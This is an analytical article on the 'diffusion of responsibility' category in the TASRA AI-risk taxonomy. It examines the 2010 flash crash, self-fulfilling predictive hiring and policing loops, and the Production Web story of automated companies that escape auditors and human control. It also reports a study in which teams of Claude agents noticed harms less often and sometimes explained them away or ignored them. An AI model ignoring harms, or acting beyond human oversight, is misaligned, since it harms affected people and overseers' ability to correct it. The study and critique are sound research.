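# Diffusion of responsibility in the TASRA taxonomy: self-fulfilling pessimism and the Production Web

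## What TASRA means by harm with no one primarily responsible

Diffusion of responsibility means that many parties contribute to an outcome and none of them is primarily responsible for it. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023), short for "A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", uses the phrase for the first of its six categories of harm that AI could do to a whole society. The paper illustrates the category with two invented stories. In one, a prediction algorithm helps bring about the arrests it predicts. In the other, a network of automated companies comes to operate without people.

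Most earlier technical papers on catastrophic risk dealt with a single advanced AI system that behaves in ways people don't want. Critch and Russell accept that this is a problem, but they wanted a taxonomy that also covers harm from interactions among many systems and from the misuse of systems that work as intended. When Critch (2023) announced *TASRA* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he wrote that he also wanted to persuade a wider audience that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to find risks.

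### The decision tree

The method comes from safety engineering. In a fault tree analysis, engineers put the failure they want to avoid at the root of a tree and split it with a test, such as whether a given subsystem is working, then split each branch again. If the answers at each split cover all the possibilities, the end points together cover every way the failure could happen.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy is a decision tree that starts from the condition that AI technology causes harm at a societal scale. Five yes-or-no questions about accountability then divide such harm into six types. The questions cover whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

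- Type 1, diffusion of responsibility: no unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology.
- Type 2, "bigger than expected": a unified group created it and did not expect a major effect on society.
- Type 3, "worse than expected": the creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk.
- Type 4, willful indifference: the creators foresaw harm and accepted it as a side effect of something else, such as profit.
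- Type 5, criminal weaponization: the creators meant to do harm and were not acting for a state.
- Type 6, state weaponization: the creators meant to do harm and were acting for a state.

An exhaustive list of risks is easy to produce but can be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They defend sorting by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work against them.

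The first question is about how many creators there are, the next three are about what they expected or wanted, and the fifth is about whether they were acting for a state. The last four questions make sense only if the creators are an identifiable group. Critch and Russell criticize an earlier taxonomy, published by Roman Yampolskiy in 2015, for assuming that such a group exists. When several systems interact and their builders had different objectives, there may be no "creator's intent".

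### Type 1 as a residual category

Critch and Russell define Type 1 as "premised on no single institution being primarily responsible for creating the problematic technology". The word "primarily" means that many institutions can each bear some responsibility for a Type 1 harm, and some of them may have behaved badly. In its conclusion, *TASRA* (2023) says there may be no single party that mainly deserves the blame.

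TASRA's wording of Type 1 varies slightly. The question in the decision tree is about who created the technology, the description beside it adds the technology's use, and the main text adds its deployment. The difference matters for the prediction story, where identifiable scientists write the algorithm but the damage comes from how employers and police use it. If only creation counts, that story could fall outside Type 1.

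Critch and Russell also call Type 1 a hedge in case Types 2 to 6 are not exhaustive. It works as one because anything without a unified creator is classified as Type 1 before intent is considered. An analyst using the tree therefore cannot omit a harm merely because no one in particular is responsible for it, which is how such harms tend to be overlooked.

Type 1 is defined by the lack of a main culprit. It includes both a market crash lasting minutes and an economy that drifts away from human needs over years, so knowing that a harm is Type 1 reveals little about its mechanism or remedy. The order of the questions in the decision tree also hides information. If ten companies jointly produce a harm and nine of them foresaw it and did not care, the case is classified as Type 1 before the question about indifference comes up. *AI Risk Repository* (2024), a project to merge many published classifications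 of AI risk, ran into a related difficulty. Broad categories such as "Diffusion of responsibility" did not map onto narrower ones such as "Misuse", so the project built two separate classification systems.

The category has a forerunner. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already used an exhaustive tree with the same first question, though for a much narrower outcome. Their subject was misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI. An AI technology is prepotent, in their vocabulary, if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. It is misaligned if humans could not survive the result. Their Type 1a, "uncoordinated MPAI development", covers cases in which no single development team was primarily responsible for the technology. (This label has nothing to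 do with TASRA's Story 1a.)

In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A deploys a powerful system that manages machine learning development online. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system or tried to align one. Some members of each may have seen the danger, but local incentives kept both groups working on their products. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions and warn of "AI pollution", a buildup of public algorithms and hardware that are dangerous in combination, though each is harmless by itself.

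Between 2020 and 2023, the outcome widened from human extinction to any society-scale harm, and the unit of responsibility from a development team to an institution. A clear advantage of the wider version is that it can cover events that have already happened.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

TASRA's only real-world example of Type 1 is the "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies drove down the US stock market within minutes. The standard account is the joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that report at length and adds an analysis of account-level trading records.

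At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is an electronically traded future on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to supply 9 percent of the volume traded in the preceding minute, with no limit on price or speed. The company had earlier combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about twenty minutes.

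High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, absorbed some of the early selling and then began to sell too. As volume rose, the fund's program placed more orders, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). But volume was a poor guide to demand. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more, according to figures from the regulators' report reproduced in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Meanwhile, arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

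*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) estimates that the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes during the crash, then regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. At the low point, about $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. Some individual securities fared far worse than the index, and more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes before.

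During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were close to their earlier level. People canceled some of the wilder trades later, so Critch and Russell are only partly right that humans were able to intervene afterward and reverse the damage. A rule that people had written in advance stopped the fall, so the episode is a better argument for building safeguards into a system than for relying on human rescue after the event.

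The trading records give them some support on the central point. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to prices much as they had on the three previous days, even when prices fell on 6 May. The less active go-betweens, which the paper labels Market Makers, did change their pattern of trading. The sale of 75,000 contracts was far more than the two groups were willing to hold, since their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000. "There was no one culprit," CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*, a statement issued the day the report came out.

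Five years later, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. He had placed large sell orders that he never meant to carry out, a practice known as spoofing. The CFTC's complaint, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, stated that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that Sarao pleaded guilty to one count each of spoofing and wire fraud. He had originally faced 22 counts and a theoretical maximum sentence of 380 years, but in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

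Sarao's prosecution does little to undermine the claim that nobody was primarily responsible for the crash. It does show that not everyone involved was innocent, but TASRA doesn't claim otherwise. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. They blamed market conditions and a large sell order executed in an unusually disruptive way.

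That finding is more awkward for TASRA than the Sarao case, because the sell order came from a single company that chose a crude program. If "the technology" means that program, a unified institution is responsible for it, and the crash looks like Type 2, bigger than expected. If it means the whole set of programs trading against one another, nobody created it and Type 1 fits. Critch and Russell clearly intend the second reading, which has some support because the E-mini market had absorbed two single-day sales of that size or larger in the previous twelve months. Still, the classification depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the technology, and the decision tree has no rule for this.

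### Three senses of diffusion

The phrase has two other meanings in recent research, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the others. In formal work from 2025, Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao use it for an outcome that several agents could each have prevented. Groups A and B fit this definition because either could have prevented the result by withholding its release. Carbon emissions mostly do not fit, because a small country cannot stop global warming by itself, though TASRA's category includes both cases.

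In its oldest meaning, diffusion of responsibility is when individuals do less because others are present. This meaning comes from social psychology, where John Darley and Bibb Latané studied bystanders in emergencies in the 1960s. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in AI agents. They gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, with one acting as project manager and eight as coders. The manager split the work into eight modules, and the coders had no direct contact with one another. The experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for a typical combination of model and setup.

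In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 95 percent of cases meant spending an average of at least $1,445 per patient. Because the agents couldn't meet both goals, the researchers could see which one they gave up.

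In teams it was more often safety. The share of sepsis cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the set, and by about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For the two weaker models it fell by 5 points or less. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview lost the least, at 3 points, and the others lost 12 to 17, so greater capability did not reliably close the gap.

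To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results, and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Averaged over the five models, at least one agent noticed harm in only 27 percent of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task and 7 percent on the recommender task. Agents that did notice a problem sometimes assigned it to a colleague, explained it away, or ignored it.

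The table gives each arrangement's gain in safety score over the ordinary team, averaged across models, and how much of the sepsis gain the three recorded behaviors account for.

| Arrangement | Sepsis gain (points) | Share of sepsis gain accounted for | Recommender gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with a designated safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
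| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The most dependable remedy was to combine this role with a written specification. Peer review did not reliably help on either task. On sepsis, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap, which fits the bystander account fairly well.

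The explanation is much weaker for the recommender. The three behaviors account for only 16 percent of the single agent's advantage there, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. Even the sepsis percentages are not causal estimates, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but only observed the behaviors.

These were also teams working on a shared task for one operator, not separate institutions. Harm from such a team would not normally count as Type 1, because the operator is a unified group that is responsible for it. The remedy also depends on having a single operator, whose project manager could appoint an agent as safety lead and give it authority over all the code. Competing companies have no shared manager, and a safety lead inside one firm cannot rewrite another firm's software.

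## The self-fulfilling pessimism story: how a prediction helps cause what it predicts

In TASRA's Story 1a, scientists build an algorithm that answers questions about a person from information anyone can find or buy, such as social media posts, résumés and browsing history. They release it free to the public. Employers start asking it whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within the next year, and they reject applicants when the answer is yes. Courts and regulators try to stop this on privacy grounds but have little success, because the information is publicly available.

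Innocent people who resemble past offenders now struggle to find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Because unemployment predicts property crime, the algorithm directs police toward people without jobs, and police arrest more of these people. Some of the arrests are discussed on social media, which gives the algorithm new data. The predicted risk for those people rises, and they find it even harder to get hired.

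The prediction raises arrests in two ways. People who lose work because of the screening commit thefts that they would not otherwise have committed. Police also look harder at one group, so a larger share of that group's crimes leads to an arrest, even if its members commit no more crime than before. Which of the two led to an arrest is not evident from the arrest record, but they need different remedies, because finding people jobs would reduce theft but would not correct lopsided policing.

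### A worked example

Critch and Russell give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Let u be the unemployment rate in the group that the algorithm marks down, and a the share of the group that police arrest in a year, both in percent:

u = 5 + k·a

a = 2 + m·u

The number k measures how strongly employers react to the group's arrest rate, and m measures how strongly arrests respond to unemployment, through theft and policing combined. The table gives the levels at which the two rates settle.

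| Situation | k | m | Arrests (a) | Unemployment (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening or police targeting | 0 | 0.2 | 3% | 5% |
| Police targeting only | 0 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 5% |
| Screening only | 2 | 0.2 | 5% | 15% |
| Screening and police targeting | 2 | 0.3 | 8.75% | 22.5% |

With screening only, the rates rise in steps. Employers react to the original arrest rate of 3 percent, and unemployment jumps from 5 to 11 percent. That raises the arrest rate to 4.2 percent, which raises unemployment to 13.4 percent. The steps keep shrinking as the arrest rate approaches 5 percent and unemployment approaches 15 percent.

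The steps shrink because each extra point of arrests adds only k·m, or 0.4, points in the next round. Solving the two equations gives a = (2 + 5m) / (1 − k·m), and the loop settles only if k·m is below 1. If k were 4 and m were 0.3, k·m would be 1.2, so each round would add more than the last and the rates would climb until something outside the equations stopped them.

Police targeting alone adds half a point to arrests and screening alone adds two points, but together they add 5.75. More than half of the increase therefore comes from the interaction between the two. An employer who studied only the effect of screening, or a police chief who studied only the effect of targeting, would miss that part.

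### Why an accuracy test would not reveal the harm

The natural way to check a prediction algorithm is to see whether its predictions come true. In Story 1a they do, partly because people act on them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in medicine. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. But these tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit. They die sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short survivors better than before.

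Van Amsterdam and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it. They proved that a model can harm a group while the model's AUC stays the same or rises. Their proof assumes two groups and a previous policy of treating either everyone or no one. In numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

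Hiring fits the theorem if the job is the treatment and avoiding arrest is the good outcome. Suppose employers used to consider everyone and now reject the group with the higher predicted risk. If a job lowers everyone's chance of arrest, the rejected group is worse off and the algorithm's AUC doesn't fall.

A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would do better at first. In the worked example, a model built before screening began would predict that 3 percent of the group would be arrested, and the actual rate would rise to 5 percent. But the algorithm in Story 1a keeps taking in new data, so its prediction would soon rise to 5 percent too, and the gap would disappear. A better test would compare similar people with and without screening, as in a clinical trial.

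### Unemployment and theft

Critch and Russell cite a 2001 study by Steven Raphael and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer for the effect of unemployment on crime. Raphael and Winter-Ebmer compared US states over time. Crime can also raise unemployment by driving away employers, so they used swings in defense contracts and oil prices, which change a state's unemployment for reasons that have little to do with its crime. They found that higher unemployment raised property crime.

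This is good evidence for the offending channel, but it concerns whole states where many people lose work at once. It doesn't show how often a person turns to theft when an algorithm shuts them out of jobs in a healthy economy. That person might get help more easily from relatives with jobs, or might be out of work for much longer.

### Feedback in policing

Research on the detection channel is mostly about places, not people. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated how police in Oakland, California, would look for drug crime using PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. They combined police records with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. As the simulated police fed their discoveries back into the program, it kept sending them to the same neighborhoods, and its predictions drifted away from the true pattern of drug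 use.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens. In its model, an urn holds balls of two colors, one for each area. Each day someone draws a ball, and its color decides where the only police officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely. If the true crime rates are 10 and 11 percent, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second area. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of the officer's time is random, and the starting mix of balls determines the odds.

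Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the data no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the distortion, but their formula implies that it can become small. With crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the quieter area should get just under 48 percent of patrols. It gets about 38 percent if reports make up a tenth of the weight in the data, and about 46 percent if they make up half. Victims often report theft, the crime in Story 1a, whereas police mostly have to discover drug offenses themselves, so the Oakland result applies less well to the story than it first appears to. Still, a victim's report often doesn't identify the thief, so an algorithm could still influence whom the police suspect.

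A more recent simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), used real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with two versions of hot spots policing, an older practice that sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. The simulation ran each method for 300 days in eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents' reports counted.

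PredPol's method had the best average accuracy in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in average police share. But its distribution of police across neighborhoods became more unequal over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six for hot spots policing based on a month of records and three for the version with a longer history. When it used records of aggravated assault, PredPol's method shifted police toward Black neighborhoods, but with records of all crimes it usually shifted them toward White ones.

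These results make it hard to attribute the feedback to AI in particular, since the older practice has the same problem. They also cover only half of Story 1a. Semsar and colleagues used historical crime records and did not model any effect of policing on crime, so nobody in the simulation loses a job or starts to steal because of policing. Real-world evidence is thinner. A 2018 field trial in Los Angeles, which Semsar and colleagues summarize, found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. But the trial did not examine the effects of years of feedback.

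### When many employers use the same tool

One employer's rejection does limited damage if others judge the applicant afresh. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when they don't, using about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Models from one vendor, pymetrics, assessed every application. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, and the models recommended those whose play resembled that of current employees. Employers typically rejected the rest. The vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect several applications.

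Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment, in which researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies with no single vendor in common. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to the share expected by chance.

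When pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But people apply to only some jobs. In a simulation where they applied to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The data end with the vendor's recommendation, so they don't show who was out of work or for how long. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan think that critics of shared algorithms have overlooked this difference. They point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. When three people compete for two jobs, one misses out whether or not the employers share a ranking, though a shared algorithm may change which one.

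This objection limits Story 1a but doesn't refute it. In the worked example, u has to be the disfavored group's unemployment rate, because the jobs its members lose mostly go to other people. If arrests respond to unemployment equally in every group, the total number of arrests doesn't rise either, and the harm is that unemployment and arrests are concentrated on the same people. The total rises only if something else changes, for example if police watch the disfavored group more closely or if long unemployment leads to more theft than short spells do.

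None of these studies followed people through the whole loop, from a screening score to unemployment, theft, arrest and a worse score. Real-world evidence supports the effect of unemployment on property crime and the correlation between rejections from one vendor's models. The evidence for the policing feedback comes mainly from simulations. None of the studies measured k, the effect of predicted arrests on a group's unemployment, so they can't show whether a real loop would fade out or keep growing.

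### Who is responsible for Story 1a?

A lawsuit in California, *Mobley v. Workday*, raises a similar question. Job applicants allege that AI screening tools from Workday, a business software company, discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 a judge also refused to throw out claims under California law (Hoff, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

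More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break it up and to reject broader classes that could include millions of applicants. The company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the tools, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. The judge is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

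If Workday is right, responsibility is spread over hundreds of employers, much as in Type 1. If the applicants win, the law will place a good part of it on the vendor. So whether a harm has a main culprit can depend on legal rules as well as on who did what.

The scientists are the candidates for main culprit in Story 1a. If we judge the story only by who created the algorithm, it belongs in Type 2, "bigger than expected". It might even belong in Type 3, "worse than expected", since people who publish a tool for answering questions about anyone could well expect a major effect. Critch and Russell come close to conceding the overlap when they open their discussion of Type 2 by remarking that the stories they have already told show how a technology's reach can grow when people copy or modify it.

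Type 1 still fits the loop as a whole better. The scientists did not choose the employers' question or send the police after unemployed people, and in the worked example most of the extra arrests come from the combination of screening and targeting. But the label diverts attention from what the scientists could have done, such as blocking questions about arrest or releasing the algorithm under a license that barred its use in hiring.

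### From one group to everyone

Critch and Russell observe that in Story 1a "a subset of humanity becomes unfairly disempowered" and claim that the same could happen to all of humanity. The story gives this claim little support. Its algorithm harms people by ranking them below others, and employers who reject one applicant still need to hire someone. Even if the feedback loop ran unchecked, a favored group would still have jobs and control of the police.

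Everyone would lose out only if employers stopped needing human workers at all, and better predictions about people would not cause that. Rather than relying on screening, Critch and Russell base the claim on industries that could supply one another without human involvement. This is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence. As in Story 1a, though, many separate users of a technology, each with an ordinary reason for using it, could sustain a harm that none of them intended.

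## The Production Web: how an automated economy could stop needing people

In TASRA's Story 1b, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into "management assistants". The software reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them. The tools spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at many levels, sometimes including chief executives. One company then develops a version that writes software and can upgrade the management assistant itself.

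Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. At first, goods get cheaper, life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Some companies insist on keeping human workers, but they can't match their automated competitors' prices. Eventually almost every company has either automated fully or closed.

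The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Critch and Russell name companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and logistics, and a new kind of "precision manufacturing". The precision manufacturers' robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together, these companies form the Production Web, which can operate without input from other companies. For example, utilities could power the factories, which could build the machines that the utilities, miners and builders use. The web also sells plenty of cheap goods to everyone else.

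Then things slowly go wrong. Auditors can't work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, because the companies leave no paper trail that a person could easily follow. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the Production Web for their basic needs and can't stop it. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen while the climate deteriorates.

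People must decide, at a late stage, when and how to shut the web down by force. In the best case, they succeed but then endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst case, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organize a defense.

### Why automated companies would trade with one another

Critch and Russell attribute the handover of control to two competitive pressures. Companies automate internally to work faster, and they prefer automated trading partners because deals with them close sooner.

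A hypothetical deal shows how these pressures are connected. It takes ten rounds of offers, and each company replies once per round. A human-run company takes a day to reply and an automated one takes a minute. Two human-run companies need 20 days to reach a deal. If one automates, they still need just over 10 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for the human-run company. If both automate, they need 20 minutes. The first company to automate therefore has much more to gain from a faster partner than from faster software of its own.

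This could explain how a cluster of automated companies forms without anyone planning it. But speed matters less in the web's industries than in finance. Saving ten days on a contract makes little difference to a building that takes two years to finish, and a slow supplier with a low price could keep its customers. In the story itself, human-run companies fail mainly because they are too expensive. Cost probably matters more than Critch and Russell's emphasis on speed suggests.

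TASRA also uses analogies to argue that people could lose control of an industry they had created. One of these is the fossil fuel industry, which is hard to shut down or regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. This analogy is good evidence that a society can become unable to give up something that harms it, but poor evidence for the closed loop, because oil companies would be ruined without human customers.

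The acacia ant analogy has a similar limitation. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. But the trees benefit from the ants, while the companies in a closed loop would get nothing from people. Critch and Russell's example of algal blooms fits the end of the story better, because algae live on sunlight and materials from the sea, need nothing from people, and sometimes poison swimmers. However, it can't illustrate dependence, because nobody relies on an algal bloom for food or housing.

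### Earlier versions of the story

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. Later, an automated investment fund owns the company, whose batteries power trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. In Alexander's simplest closed loop, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Because each accepts the other's product as payment, they could keep expanding whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots.

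Alexander doubted that such a loop would form except by accident, because the first companies sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. But companies that prefer fast trading partners could form a loop unintentionally in the course of ordinary business, which partly answers this doubt. Alexander also expected superintelligent AI to emerge from a laboratory before a whole economy could develop around it.

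Critch and Krueger included a similar scenario in ARCHES in 2020, as Type 2b, "economic displacement of humans". In it, idealists set up autonomous corporations to make industries such as finance or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. These corporations might later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose the influence that comes from having something to trade.

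Critch and Krueger treated this displacement as a hazardous social condition that makes catastrophe more likely. The machine economy as a whole could become prepotent, or unstoppable, with no single party responsible for deploying it. This would be a case of ARCHES Type 1a. They noted that Alan Turing made a similar argument in 1951.

The Production Web appeared under that name in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy". Critch told four versions of the story, which the table compares with TASRA's.

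| Version | What companies automate first | Why governments don't stop it | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 version 1a | Management | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies, which leaves no paper trail | Extinction |
| 2021 version 1b | Software engineering | Same as 2021 version 1a | Extinction |
| 2021 version 1c | Management, with some banks automating too | Countries relax their rules to attract companies | Extinction |
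| 2021 version 1d | Bargaining between companies | The change is fast and seems beneficial | Extinction |
| TASRA's Story 1b (2023) | Management | Auditors can't follow the companies' activities | Costly shutdown, war or extinction |

In version 1c of the Production Web story, from 2021, governments demand detailed reports from the companies and their banks. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, so stricter countries must loosen theirs or fall behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story with a similar race, in which countries offer tax breaks to automated companies because these companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals.

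Version 1d, from 2021, is much faster. A fictional company releases free bargaining software, and developers use it to create decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online organizations run by software. Five DAOs exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have made deals with almost every major company. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. The slower versions are easier to take seriously because they don't need construction nearly this fast.

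### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch wrote several versions of the Production Web story to show that different events could lead to the same outcome. He calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), a process that tends to reach the same result no matter which participants carry out its steps.

His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead along the way. If you wanted to keep one person away from the restaurant, it might be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that person alone.

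Critch argues that a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does. In the Production Web, the control loop is competition. A company that keeps slower human workers loses business to one that doesn't. The order in which jobs are automated, such as whether managers or engineers are automated first, makes little difference to the outcome. Persuading one company to hold back wouldn't help much, since a competitor could take its place.

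The same disaster can therefore have two explanations. In Critch's agent-focused explanation, many parties contributed and none was primarily responsible, which is nearly TASRA's definition of Type 1. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competition to increase production gradually took control away from people and then drove them extinct. Critch considers the two compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body. But the first suggests giving every company and AI system a strong preference against marginalizing people, while the second suggests reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to interact.

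Critch wrote all four versions to end the same way, so they illustrate robustness but don't demonstrate it. Whether real competition is this hard to resist is an empirical question. A commenter who otherwise praised the post doubted its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. The commenter noted that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. Such delays would give people more time to respond, but they would change the outcome only if they affected most of the market.

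### What TASRA changed

In 2021, Critch loosely described each company's objective as "maximizing production" within its industry. In TASRA, the companies pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. The TASRA version is more believable, since software trained on business decisions would probably pick up ordinary business goals. But it also makes the ending harder to explain, because a company that cares about profit and status has more reason to please people than one that produces as much as it can.

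TASRA also changes the order of events. In the 2021 version 1a, a group of mostly automated companies forms the web first, and one of them then develops the engineering software that helps replace their remaining workers. In TASRA, the engineering software comes earlier, and almost all companies automate or fail before the web forms, so few people still have jobs by then.

The new ending leaves people a chance of survival, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the story. Critch and Russell kept the 2021 statement that people are "unable to stop them from operating", then described a best case in which people do stop them. The two passages are consistent only if shutdown is possible but so damaging that people put it off.

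### Doing without workers and doing without customers

An economy that doesn't need human workers may still need human customers. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which nobody works in manufacturing or management. The economy's goal is to maximize production, weighted by the prices people are willing to pay, so human demand still determines what the machines make. Alexander's steel and robot companies, by contrast, have neither human workers nor human customers.

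Story 1b moves from the first kind of economy to the second with little explanation. When the web forms, it still sells cheap goods to people. Later, according to Critch and Russell, its companies have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". But companies that can survive without human customers would still have a reason to take their money. The incentive disappears only if people have little left to spend or if other buyers offer more.

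The depletion at the end of the story seems more likely to come from competition with other buyers. An automated factory could harm people while still selling to them, by paying more for land or water than farmers can. Critch and Krueger came closer to this mechanism in ARCHES, where the danger is that most people have "no power to bid" for humanity's preservation. People who own shares or receive public payments could still bid, so the danger depends partly on who owns the companies.

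### When automation could pay for itself

A closed loop also has to finance its own growth. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model the point at which automation no longer needs workers' savings to keep advancing. Their economy produces output Y from physical capital K, human labor L and artificial labor Λ. Artificial labor does work that people would otherwise do, but investors can own it and build more of it, as they can with machines. In the main version of the model:

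Y = K^α · M^(1−α)

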